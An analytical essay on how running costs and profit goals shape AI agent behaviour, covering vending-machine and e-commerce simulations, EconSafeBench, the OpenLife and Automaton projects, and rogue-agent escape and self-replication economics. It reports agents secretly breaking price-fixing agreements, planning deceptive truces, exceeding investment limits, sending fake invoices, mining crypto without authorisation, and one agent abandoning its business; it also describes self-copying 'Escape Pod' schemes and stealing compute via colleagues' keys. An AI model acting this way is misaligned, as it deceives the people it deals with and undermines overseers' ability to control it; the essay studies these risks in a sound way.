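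Fable 5 often recognised that what it was doing was wrong. In one run it ruled out price fixing as unethical and illegal, but later considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model refuses conduct that is easy to detect rather than conduct that does serious harm. Another possible explanation is that training covered plain fraud more thoroughly than quiet agreements between sellers.

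### The July round

On 24 July 2026, Andon Labs ran a round between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol then proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that all of them would sell out within days at a profit. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

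Andon Labs notes that Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so each agent, like the sellers in the worked example, could win nearly every customer by slightly undercutting the agreed price. The fixed end of the year weakens agreements further. No agent has a reason to keep an agreement on the last day, when there is no future business to lose, and an agent that expects this has less reason to keep one the day before.

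According to TechFeed, Opus 5 then accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it, and lowered its own price. Sol asked the management to punish Opus 5. Opus 5 proposed that each agent sell different products, but it rejected another price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. That law also forbids competitors to divide up a market, so Opus 5's knowledge of it did little to guide its behaviour. Opus 5 later offered a truce in the price war while planning, in its private reasoning, to appear cooperative and keep undercutting the others on its most profitable products.

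Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3 across its Arena runs. These counts don't adjust for how many agreements each agent made, and an agent that makes more has more to break. In one especially damaging case, Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, during which both rivals were undercutting Kimi K3's prices.

Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A rival that accepted would save on stock but could no longer compete on price. Fable 5 had also planned to make rivals depend on it in this way. This arrangement gives an agent more reliable control over prices than a promise would, because the agent can stop deliveries to a rival that breaks the terms.

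Sol won the July round with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The better-known figure of $11,182 is Opus 5's average over five runs of Vending-Bench 2, which it played alone. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both present this average as the result of competition between agents. The mistake makes collusion look more profitable than it was, because Opus 5 had no rivals to make agreements with in those five runs and lost when it did have rivals. Its solo average was a record, well above the just over $8,000 that Futurism reported for Opus 4.6.

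Refusing refunds didn't earn Opus 5 much either. According to TechRepublic, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while Sol paid $655. Even if Opus 5 owed its customers as much as Sol paid, not paying them saved it only about $108 a run.

### Cash buffers and bankruptcy

The Arena is a weak test of solvency because its fee is so low. Insolvency is a greater danger in E-Commerce Bench, where an agent starts with ¥100,000 and can run up to four stores, each costing ¥60 to ¥130 a day. The agent pays for stock and shipping immediately, but the platform holds the money from a sale for nine days after shipping. The agent then has to transfer the money to the bank account it uses to pay bills. If that account is below zero for ten consecutive days, the run ends in bankruptcy. The agent is told this rule, but its assigned goal is to finish the year with as much money as possible.

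Fan and colleagues ran each of the 18 models five times. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, usually because the agent had stock it could not sell. Qwen3.5-Plus went bankrupt four times, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro twice each. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four stores with goods in January, and by May storage alone cost it about ¥426 a day.

Several agents overdrew their bank accounts even though they had the money. Across all the runs, the bank account was below zero on 177 days, and on 66 of those days the agent could have covered the shortfall by transferring money it had already earned. The transfer is free, and the simulation reminds an agent when its bank balance no longer covers the day's operating costs, so an agent closely watching its solvency would be unlikely to miss the problem. Like the Energy Society agents that kept spending on tokens they couldn't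 afford, these agents often failed to protect their balance despite having a good reason to.

Fan and colleagues conclude that a large cash buffer helps a business survive but limits its growth. The three models that kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run never went bankrupt, but they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh by final assets. The two biggest earners, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, kept the smallest average buffers of the 14 models that never failed.

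This matches the theory that an agent that wants money for a further purpose should stop saving at some point, but the evidence is thin. Sol and Fable 5 survived every run with small cash buffers, so avoiding bankruptcy did not require holding a lot of cash. They may have needed less because they were better at choosing stock that sold quickly. To measure the effect of a buffer, researchers would have to make the same model hold different amounts of cash.

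GPT-5.5's results show more clearly how a profit goal differs from a survival goal. It went bankrupt on day 17 in two of its five runs, before receiving any income. Its average across all five runs was still ¥702,000, the third highest. If an agent aims only to maximize its expected balance at the end of the year, a strategy like this can be better than a safe one that earns ¥250,000 every time. An agent that mainly aimed to stay in operation would choose the safe strategy. GPT-5.5 may not have weighed the risk in this way, but ranking models by average balance rewards those that take such risks.

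### Breaking rules to meet a target

Nobody told the Arena agents to fix prices or lie to suppliers. The EconSafeBench benchmark tests more systematically whether an economic goal leads to misconduct nobody requested. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight models 828 decisions in areas such as investment, lending, hiring and online sales. Each decision came with a rule the agent could break, such as a limit on risky investments or a minimum wage. In some cases the user asked the agent to break the rule, in others a manager, client or other character pressed it to do so, and in the rest it had only a performance goal.

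Overall, the models broke the rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of the cases where they acted. With only a performance goal, the range was 10.1% to 29.5%. Not all of these violations were attempts to reach the goal. The benchmark also counts actions such as offering a woman a lower salary than an equally qualified man, which could reflect bias learned from training data.

A limit on the size of an investment provides a cleaner test, because exceeding it can directly increase returns. When the user asked the agent to exceed the limit, all eight models refused every time. When the agent had only a target for returns, two models exceeded the limit in more than 90% of cases, and two others in more than 30%. Developers train models to refuse requests to break rules, but this training may not help much when the reason to break a rule comes from the agent's own task. This could also explain why Fable 5 refused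 to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs pushed it to, but proposed cartels on its own initiative.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods with a memory of earlier decisions. The target kept rising in one version and stayed the same in a matched version. Some agents that obeyed the rules at first began to break them as the target rose. An operator who tests an agent briefly with an easy target could therefore miss this rule-breaking.

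### Profit or survival

The main objection to using any of these tests as evidence of self-preservation is that the agents were told to make money. EconSafeBench strengthens this objection. In its single decisions, nothing carries over to the next case, so the agent has no future operation to protect, but some models still broke rules to reach a target. A performance goal can therefore produce this kind of misconduct without survival pressure.

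The Arena results support the same conclusion. An agent with $7,000 could pay the $2 daily fee for more than nine years, so Opus 5 and Sol did not need a cartel to stay solvent. Sol's one-cent undercut may have been aimed at beating its rivals, not simply at making money. Andon Labs describes the goal as maximising the agent's own balance, but TechRepublic says that each model's mission was to make more money than the others. Under the second goal, an agent gains nothing from an agreement that raises everyone's profits equally, and does best by breaking one that the others keep.

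The tests support one part of the argument for instrumental goals, because agents given a goal and a set of tools worked out for themselves that allies, control over supply and a reputation for deep reserves could help. But every agent had much the same final goal, so this is not evidence that agents with different goals converge on the same methods. GPT-5.5 also had this goal, and it won without ever accepting a price agreement in the June runs. So the goal alone does not determine the method, and models may form cartels because they have learned to associate them with ruthless business, rather than because a cartel is the best plan they could find.

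A second part of the objection is that the agents did not pay for their own computing, which is true of E-Commerce Bench. Fable 5 earned about ¥479 per tool call and Gemini 3.1 Pro about ¥19, so a charge of ¥20 per call would have eliminated Gemini's profit and cut Fable's by about 4%.

The objection is less accurate for Vending-Bench 2. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent's instructions include a price of $100 per million output tokens. A run involves 60 to 100 million tokens. At that price, all of them would cost $6,000 to $10,000, about as much as the best agents have left at the end of the year. The charge would be far lower if, as seems likely, most of those tokens are text that the agent rereads with every message. The price does seem to have affected at least one decision, since Opus 5 reasoned in one run that ignoring refund emails would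 save both money and tokens. Still, the balance is simulated, and somebody else pays the real computing bill.

In the 2025 runs, weaker agents that believed they were about to fail rarely made an effective attempt to survive. The messages from the three agents described here were full of fear, but two of them gave up on businesses they could have saved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the run. It declared the business closed with most of its money left, tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime, and refused to carry on. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting balance. Gemini 2.0 Flash begged for something to do and wrote about its "existential dread", but later discovered that its goods had arrived and sold some of them.

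Only one of these experiments varied the running cost without changing the goal. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with a daily fee of $0, $2 or $5, five times at each level. At $5, every run ended within 100 days. At $0, the agent had more money for stock and no fee that could bankrupt it, but it did not sell more. It often just waited for the next day, which Backlund and Petersson attribute to the lack of pressure from a recurring cost. GPT-4o mini is an old and weak model that also got stuck in many runs with the normal fee, so this is only weak evidence that running costs make agents work harder. Varying the fee in the Arena with current models would be more informative. If those models fixed prices as often at $0 a day as at a fee high enough to threaten them, the risk of insolvency would not be driving their cartels.

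## OpenLife and Automaton: agents run on a budget in the real world

Two projects in early 2026 tied an agent's operation to an actual budget, unlike the vending-machine simulations. OpenLife, run by researchers in Japan, gave its agents a fixed sum for model calls but assigned them no task. Automaton, an open-source program, gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet to buy its own servers and model calls. Agents in both projects have looked for paid work, but there is no reliable evidence that any has covered its running costs.

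### A $600 budget and no task

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly the first twelve weeks of a project that began in late March 2026 with one agent, named sami, and grew to six. The researchers belong to the group that ran the Sugarscape study. Their 2024 LIFE project looked for the minimal conditions under which programs on a blockchain could live for themselves by acquiring resources and copying themselves. OpenLife applies this idea to language-model agents that can send email, publish online, write software and take payments. Two of the six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4 26B, an open model on a local machine.

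Each model call reduces an agent's balance, and Masumori and colleagues count insolvency as death. The starting balance was $600. In *$600 to Live* (2026), a post published under the name sami openlife, the agent sami wrote that this was enough for thirty days at $20 a day, and that its instructions were "Live freely".

A timer called a heartbeat wakes the agent at regular intervals. Because the underlying model keeps no memory between sessions, the agent reads its own files to find out who it is and what it was doing. This reading uses tokens even when the agent has nothing to do.

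At first the heartbeat came every five minutes, and each wake-up cost a few cents. In *Week 1* (2026), sami openlife wrote that 85% of its budget went on waking up. That is plausible, since 288 wake-ups a day at 6 cents each would use about $17 of the $20. Waking every half hour, the interval sami mentions later that week, would cost about $3 a day.

The researchers, rather than the agent, solved this problem by lengthening the interval. The agent then chose the name sami, from a Japanese word for waking, and rewrote the file that describes its identity as a message to the next session. Masumori and colleagues read this as evidence that a threat to an agent's persistence can change how it describes itself. It is weaker evidence of self-preservation, because the rewriting did not save any money. The researchers later let agents set their own intervals. A good test of saving would be to check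 if agents chose longer intervals as their money ran down, but the paper does not give the intervals they chose.

### Income against costs

No agent earned enough to keep going before its $600 ran out. From 9 May, Masumori and colleagues kept the agents running with what they call a basic income of $15 a day.

The best-documented attempts to earn money are sami's, described mainly in two of its posts, *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (2026) and *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*.

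| Source of income | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards for fixing code on GitHub | Four submissions worth up to $375, but the project's page disappeared; GitHub later banned the account |
| NEAR Agent Market, a job market for agents | The market rejected every bid |
| Articles on dev.to | The site banned the account after about a month of regular posts |
| Articles on Zenn, a Japanese technology site | The site suspended the account |
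| Articles on Qiita | Limits on posting made the site impractical |
| ClawGig, where agents advertise their services | No jobs came |
| A contract to build a bot | $50 |
| A book of its own essays | $5 |

A stranger bought the book in mid-June, on the project's 85th day. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income that an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any task they had assigned. They do not mention the $50 contract, which sami dates to its second week, so they may have helped arrange it.

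The agent's accounts of its spending are unreliable. In *What $15 a Day Buys You*, sami put its costs at $870 after 58 days, which is 58 times $15. Three weeks later it gave a total of $2,370, which is 79 times $30, although its allowance had not doubled. The same total appears in *The paper got rejected* (2026), which sami labelled day 75.

A better estimate from the paper's figures is that sami had cost about $1,230 by day 85, assuming it used up its $600 by 9 May and its full allowance after that. This fits its spending of $101 in the first week, since $600 would last about six weeks at that rate. It had earned $55 from the contract and the book, less than 5% of what it cost. To cover its costs from the book alone, it would have had to sell three copies a day.

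Even this overstates how well the agent supported itself. Its balance paid for model calls, but people supplied servers and did repairs for free. Qu and colleagues include those costs in their break-even inequality.

Enterprise DNA, a company blog, relayed a claim from X that five of the agents ran out of money and shut down, while sami was still running five months later thanks to its own work. The blog advised readers to be cautious until they had seen the primary source. According to the paper, all six agents were running on an allowance from the researchers up to mid-June, which contradicts the claim for that period.

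Masumori and colleagues blame the shortfall partly on the agents and partly on the internet. Phone checks, CAPTCHAs and sign-up forms are designed for human users, and platforms ban accounts that behave like bots. But the researchers also found that the models were much worse at finding problems whose solutions would help them keep running than at solving problems they were given. An agent can therefore have a good instrumental reason to earn money and still be unable to work out how.

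### Changes of strategy

The agents' mass posting drew little response, and at one point somebody dismissed it as "slop". Masumori and colleagues report that the agents then adapted, moving from quantity to writing that only they could produce, from general platforms to more suitable ones, and from broadcasting to building relationships.

Human advice and audience response explain sami's switch from summarising the news to writing about itself at least as well as the threat of insolvency does. Sami wrote 32 articles in its first week. By its own account, it made the switch because someone told it to. Its essay "I Die Every 30 Minutes" then got more than 200 views, while none of its news articles got more than three.

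There is little evidence that the agents saved money. Masumori and colleagues say that the agents responded to pressure on resources by saving, waiting and being more selective, but give no counts. The agents' total activity fell after 9 May, but any spending cap would have that effect. According to sami, an agent that spent its $15 stopped until seven the next morning, when the budget reset. Nothing the agent did affected whether the next allowance arrived, so it was no longer under survival pressure. If unspent money did not carry over, the agent also had no reason to save for the following day.

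The agents also spent money on work that was unlikely to earn income. One agent, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another, sami, designed a chat room that only AI agents could enter. They may have meant some of this to attract an audience, but an agent mainly trying to stay in operation would have had reason to do less of it.

The agents' relationships are closer to the coalitions that the theory predicts. One agent exposed a fraudulent job market and warned the others. After an agent called liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it, the agents began recording how much they trusted each contact. They also built a system in which established agents vouch for one another by signing a digital fingerprint of each other's memory. A related scheme, the Escape Pod, lets an encrypted copy of an agent move to a new machine once the group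 agrees that the old one has failed.

The Escape Pod is a plan for self-preservation, though Masumori and colleagues report no case of an agent using it. It protects against a broken server but not insolvency, because the copy would still need money for model calls.

### What the researchers changed

The main problem with treating OpenLife as evidence of convergence is that its designers removed a rule against self-preservation. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform whose default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant and included the instruction "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". The researchers removed this instruction and the agents' habit of staying silent when idle. They also told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world", and changed the transcript roles from Assistant and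 User to Self and Other.

Activity that the agents started themselves then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues accept that the new framing plausibly drove much of this rise and that they cannot separate its effect from emergent behaviour. Their measure may also have inflated the rise. They count a Discord message as spontaneous if nobody else had posted in the previous 15 minutes. The cap reduced the number of messages, which probably lengthened the gaps between them, so more messages would count as spontaneous even if the agents had not become more independent.

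Masumori and colleagues date the prompt change to late April, but sami wrote that it and a human collaborator rewrote the prompt on day five. If the paper's date applies to sami, the agent spent weeks looking for paid work while its prompt still contained the clause against acquiring resources or preserving itself, which would count against the view that deleting the clause caused the search for income. If sami's date is right, nearly all of the search came after the change.

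Throughout the project, people created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. After GitHub banned sami, one collaborator set up a replacement code server within hours and another provided a cloud machine. The agents could also read about the project online, and several discussed it, so they may have learned how an artificial life form was supposed to behave.

Selection can explain little here, because the researchers rescued the agents when the original money ran out. Strict instrumental convergence is also hard to show, because these agents, like Zhang and Shang's, had no task to survive for. A better test would give pairs of agents the same model and budget and a long task, but keep the clause in the prompt of only one agent in each pair.

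Masumori and colleagues have not seen the agents seize resources, escalate harmfully or try to escape containment. They do not treat this as a safety guarantee, because people metered the agents' resources, monitored their behavior and could stop any of them.

### Automaton's four balance tiers

Conway Research's *Automaton*, released in February 2026 by the company's founder, Sigil Wen, gives the agent more control. When first started, the program creates an Ethereum wallet and obtains a key for buying services. The user supplies a "genesis prompt" that tells the agent what to do. The agent can then use stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, to rent servers, register domains and pay for language models. Many of these payments use x402, a standard that lets a program pay for an online service without a human approving each purchase.

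At every turn, the agent sees its balance and one of four tiers that depend on it.

| Tier | What happens |
|---|---|
| Normal | The agent uses the best models and wakes often |
| Low compute | It switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | It uses models as little as possible and looks for any source of revenue |
| Dead | The balance is zero and the agent stops |

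The cheaper model, the slower heartbeat and the final stop are programmed, so they are not evidence of whether an Automaton wants to survive. The language model has more discretion in the search for revenue, where it decides what to sell, to whom and at what price. But the designers prescribe the search itself, and the project's written constitution orders every agent to "earn your existence", so an Automaton that looks for customers is following an instruction.

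The programmed response to a low balance can make an agent run out of money sooner. Suppose an agent has $10, pays $1 a day for its server and $4 a day for a leading model, and earns $4.50 a day. It loses 50 cents a day and can run for twenty days. Switching to a cheaper model and waking less often cuts the cost of model calls to 20 cents a day. If the agent earns only 50 cents a day with the weaker model, it loses 70 cents a day and runs out of money after about two weeks. It should compare earnings minus costs under each option, but its tier depends only on its balance.

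An Automaton could correct this, because it can edit its own source code, install tools and change its heartbeat while running. Rate limits and a few protected files, including the constitution, restrict these changes. The software logs every modification, which could help distinguish what the agent chose to do from what it was programmed to do. If an agent that nobody had told to save money slowed its own heartbeat before any tier required it, that would be much better evidence of self-preservation than behavior the tiers impose.

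The design also lets an agent with enough money copy itself. The agent rents a new machine, puts funds in a new wallet, writes a prompt for its "child" and starts it. Conway Research expects selection to decide which lineages survive. Over many generations, selection could favour habits that no designer chose, but only if some agents earn enough to pay for their children.

### Has any Automaton paid its own way?

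No public accounts show whether the agents covered their costs. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen was vague about which strategies made money, saying that agents with a profitable method would keep it to themselves, as human traders do. That is a reason to hide a method, but publishing total income and costs would reveal much less. Wen also described loading server credits $1,000 at a time, watching agents use them up within minutes, and running his credit cards to their limits. He expected most attempts to fail and a few to do very well.

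The most detailed report from an agent, *Surviving as an AI Agent*, is no more encouraging. Posted under the name Tiphis, it presents itself as the work of Fortune Cat, an agent that had run on Conway's servers for more than 230 hours. It lists articles, paid services and research as "revenue models that actually work", but gives no income figures for any of them. The agent had about $7.61 left. All 371 of the child agents it had started were dead, but it described them as short-lived workers, so we can learn little from their deaths about selection between lineages.

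The number of agents is also weak evidence. Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, reported more than 18,000 registrations within days of the launch. Automatons register on the Base blockchain, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that only 26.9% of agents of all kinds registered there have a valid registration file. An agent's survival doesn't prove that it is earning, because its creator can add funds with a command in the software.

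Payment data suggest that the market is small. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted x402 payments on Base over 30 days in the summer of 2026. About 84,000 sellers received $639,049, an average of $7.58 each, or 25 cents a day. An OpenLife agent's allowance was about sixty times that.

A few agents could be earning much more than the average, since payments are extremely concentrated. But many payments are not purchases by independent customers. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which covers a longer period, classified 21% of x402 settlements on Base as fictitious and 64% as transfers within a cluster of linked accounts. These data do not separate out Automatons, which may also earn in other ways, such as trading on prediction markets.

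Some earlier agents with wallets brought in money, but Qu and colleagues note that most relied on a single source, typically issuing meme coins, cryptocurrencies traded largely for their popularity. Such income can satisfy the break-even condition for a time, but it depends on public attention rather than useful work and can vanish when a platform changes its rules. Automaton attracted similar speculation when members of its community launched a token called CONWAY, whose total value briefly passed $11 million and then fell sharply.

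More recent models did no better in a short trial with real money. According to AI Daily Digest (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing and cost about $3,200. Roughly $2,800 of that went on model calls, or around $133 per agent per day, nearly nine times OpenLife's allowance. Three days is little time to find a customer, so the trial is better evidence of the cost of looking for work than of what the models could earn in a year.

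### Wen's case and his critics

Wen argues that agents lack permission rather than intelligence. A model that can write a complex program still needs a person to sign in, hand over credentials or approve a payment before it can rent a $5 server. A wallet removes that obstacle. Wen also presents open development as a safety measure, because it lets people watch such agents evolve instead of discovering them after a company has built them in private.

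The project's other safeguard is the constitution. Its first law forbids harm and takes priority over survival, and its second requires honest work that others pay for voluntarily. The idea is that the need to earn keeps an agent useful, because an agent that offers nothing of value runs out of money.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, publicly told Wen that the project was wrong. ForkLog quotes him as saying that lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI is bad for the world, and that today it means "generating slop instead of solving useful problems for people". On the first point, Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) explains that the longer an agent acts before a person checks and corrects its work, the further it can drift from what people want. OpenLife gives some support to the second point, since its agents produced a great deal of writing that hardly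 anyone read, although they had people to advise them.

COAI Research's *Position* focuses on the tiers. An agent in the critical tier has the strongest reason to interpret its constitution loosely, and terms such as "harm" and "genuine value" leave it room to do so even if the text is protected. An agent that rewrites its own code can also make earlier safety tests out of date. COAI Research gives no example of an Automaton breaking its rules to survive, and thinks current versions probably cannot do serious harm.

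In the Bottleneck Labs trial, as in EconSafeBench, agents misbehaved without being told to survive. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers fake invoices totaling $12,431. Another, Muse, slept for more than 40 of its 72 hours.

Some supporters of Automaton acknowledge these risks. Bankless, a cryptocurrency media company, considered self-funding worth testing in a controlled environment because the high price of model calls is an obstacle for agents that run continuously. Wu Shuo Blockchain called for independent audits of the agents' wallets, permissions and potential to abuse survival strategies.

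Buterin also objected that an agent which depends on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic is not self-sovereign. Automatons depend on Conway's servers as well. This dependence undercuts the claim that they need no human operator, but it limits the danger for now, because any of these suppliers can cut an agent off.

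## Whether having to pay restrains dangerous agents or drives them

An Automaton's suppliers can still cut it off, and agents that nobody meant to release also depend on suppliers. A rogue agent, meaning one that acts outside its operator's control, has no sponsor to pay for its computing. Some researchers think this will limit what such agents can do. Others expect that an agent that has to get its own money may do so dishonestly.

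### Cost as a brake

A TechCrunch article from December 2026, republished in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026) as *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень*, describes paying for computing as a surprisingly mundane obstacle to rogue agents. So far, engineers have contained such agents by switching the models off. That would be harder if an agent had copied itself to other machines, but every copy needs computing power. To rent servers, an agent needs a bank account or another means of payment, which usually involves an identity check.

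In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered self-copying agents unlikely in the near term because models struggled with long tasks. Models have since copied themselves between machines in laboratory tests, so money is now a more important obstacle.

*RepliBench*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in April 2025, tested how well models could obtain resources in simulations. The models were good at renting suitable servers and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at an identity check that required a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented ID, and some drew crude ID cards out of simple shapes. The institute expected much better results once models could use newer image generators.

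The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that by the third quarter of 2025, the leading models were better at obtaining computing power and money than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. That result combines several tasks, so it doesn't show whether any model had learned to pass the identity check. The tasks were also simplified, and the Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try.

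Identity checks mainly block conventional payments. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require an identity check, and Qu and colleagues list services that sell model calls for cryptocurrency. Conventional payments are also becoming easier for agents. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services, and found that new ones increasingly let the system move money rather than only read data. An agent that already has access to its user's bank account doesn't need to pass as a person.

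Having to pay also restrains an agent because spending attracts attention. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an escaped agent would have to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that these aims conflict. For example, a large training run would make the agent easier to notice. An agent that opens hundreds of accounts to earn its server fees runs the same risk on a smaller scale.

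An agent can avoid paying for computing by stealing it. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent spent two weeks looking for credentials that would let it run leading models at the expense of Perplexity, an AI search company. Сизов presents the agent as under human direction, so the attack shows that stolen computing is worth pursuing, but not that an agent would decide to pursue it.

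Computing power may be easiest to steal inside an AI company. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, told TechCrunch that a model at such a company could find out who was on holiday and use their access keys. The model would not need a bank account or a false identity, and the company would pay for its computing. Cost is therefore a weak restraint inside AI companies, where the most capable models run first.

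Whether having to pay for their own operation restrains dangerous agents has not been fully tested. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that agents have already broken into outside systems and out of test environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical. Nobody yet knows whether an escaped agent would run out of money.

### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues accept that money is an obstacle but are more concerned about what happens once an agent overcomes it. They describe four levels of independence, each of which removes a way to stop the agent.

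| Level | What the agent can do | How people can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Use tools and work on long tasks | Its sponsor ends the program or withdraws its access |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and cover its running costs | Its host shuts down the machine, whatever its balance |
| 3. Persistent | Start copies on other machines | Hosts shut down copies faster than new ones start |
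| 4. Self-sovereign | Rewrite its methods when conditions change | No single company or authority can easily do it |

At level 3, the agent's survival depends on a race. If λ is the rate at which something happens, the copies persist when

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Cost still limits how fast an agent can launch new copies. Suppose a copy costs $50 to launch and earns $1 a day after running costs. It needs fifty days to pay for another copy, so the number of copies grows only if hosts shut down fewer than 2% of them a day. If the agent steals computing power and the launch cost falls to $5, the number can grow as long as hosts shut down fewer than 20% a day.

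### Cost as a motive

Qu and colleagues argue that a self-funding agent may drift into illegal work even if its developer meant it to do something harmless. The agent tries different ways of earning money and does more of whatever pays, and spam, phishing and other fraud may pay better than honest work. Unlike ordinary malware, which does much the same thing each time it runs, an agent can keep improving a fraud based on its results. It could also hire people for the parts it can't do online.

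The argument concerns agents whose developers gave them a fixed objective, typically long-term survival or steady revenue, so any misconduct would come at least partly from an instruction. An agent with an unrelated goal, such as the archive translator, could infer that it needs to survive or earn revenue to achieve that goal.

Suppose a client offers the translator $50 to write fake product reviews, and its goal gives it no reason to refuse except a 5% chance that the platform will notice and close its account. If its honest business clears $20 a day and it needs another hundred days to finish the archives, losing the account would cost it $2,000. The risk therefore costs $100 on average, which is more than the fee, so refusing serves its goal better. If it has no honest clients and cannot pay tomorrow's bill, it has almost nothing to lose, so accepting serves its goal better.

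Running costs put the most pressure to misbehave on agents whose honest work does not cover them. At present that may be most agents, since there is no reliable evidence that any agent in OpenLife or Automaton has covered its costs. A profitable agent has a business to protect, so it has a selfish reason to behave well as long as misbehavior is likely to be caught.

Agents also break rules when they have no bills to pay. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man's assistant carried out a hack after he asked it to book a place in a sold-out fitness class. Currency News' *When agentic AI goes rogue with crypto* (2026) describes an agent at Alibaba that used company servers to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had authorised it to seek money. EconSafeBench found similar misconduct in agents that had only a performance target.

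These cases weaken the claim that running costs are what makes agents dangerous, since a demanding goal can be enough. But the fitness-class request ends once the user has a place. An agent that pays its own way always has a reason to look for more money, because its bills keep arriving.

The closest evidence for gradual drift comes from EconSafeBench, where agents broke rules after their targets rose, but those agents had no running costs to cover. A direct test would give matched agents the same task and the same opportunity to cheat, and charge only half of them for their computing. The vending-machine runs with different daily fees came close to this but did not measure cheating.

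Qu and colleagues expect safety training to reduce but not remove the danger, by ruling out some profitable actions. They do not test how long such training would keep working in an agent that is losing money.

### Four objections and the replies

Qu and colleagues consider four reasons to doubt that fully self-sovereign agents will appear or matter.

*Developers have little reason to build agents they cannot control.* Such an agent may not serve its developer's interests. Proponents reply that independence protects the agent's income from account bans and policy changes, and that some people will release such agents as experiments. The profit argument is weak, because a developer earns nothing from an agent that keeps all its money. The proponents themselves say the first arrangements will most likely pay the developer a share, and a shared wallet also leaves the developer some control.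 The point about experiments is stronger, because Automaton is already available to anyone who wants to try it.

One objection is that companies and governments can block these agents. The reply is that an agent can spread across providers and countries, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". This is hard to reconcile with the race condition at level 3. If hosts remove copies faster than the agent can start them, the whole line dies out, so control can affect existence too. Prevalence also matters more than the reply implies, since a hundred such agents would do much less harm than a million.

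Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that legal liability will deter deployment. They answer that the original owner may have disappeared or lost control, and that liability will not deter malicious or anonymous developers. That is true of those developers, but an agent also needs hosts, payment services and usually a company that sells model calls, and these businesses can be identified. The paper itself proposes liability for people who materially help to deploy an agent or benefit from it, which would make little sense if liability deterred nobody.

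To answer the objection that dangerous agents will be too rare to matter, the paper points to early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which also seemed marginal at first, and argues that a few hard-to-stop systems can do great damage. But only an agent that steals its computing could spread like a botnet, which spreads cheaply because the owners of the hijacked machines pay for the electricity. An agent that rents its servers has to pay for every copy, which slows it down.

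The replies show that nobody can rule out self-sovereign agents, but not that such agents are likely to become common. Several of the measures the paper recommends also depend on the central control it discounts. Hosts would watch for unusual automated purchases of computing, and platforms would charge automated users or ask users to prove that they are human. Honest users would also face delays and extra checks.

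### What operators can do

Operators and governments can reduce the pressure on self-funding agents or limit the harm they do in several ways. Each has a different effect on whether agents refuse, bargain, invest or form alliances, and some make one of these behaviours more likely while weakening another.

| Measure | Mainly weakens | Could strengthen | Basis for the effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
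| Sponsor-held funds | Investing, pooling money | Price agreements, if the sponsor covers losses | Argument |
| Hard spending cap | Investing | Refusing | Argument, though caps clearly limit bills |
| Task with an end date | Investing, price agreements | Efforts to get the task extended | Argument, with some evidence of its limits |
| Pay separate from continued operation | Refusing, desperate bargaining, mutual rescue | Price agreements | Some evidence from simulations |
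| Seizable assets | Saving in order to invest | Hiding money with allies | Argument |
| Liability for deployers | None directly | Refusing, if the deployer becomes cautious | Argument |

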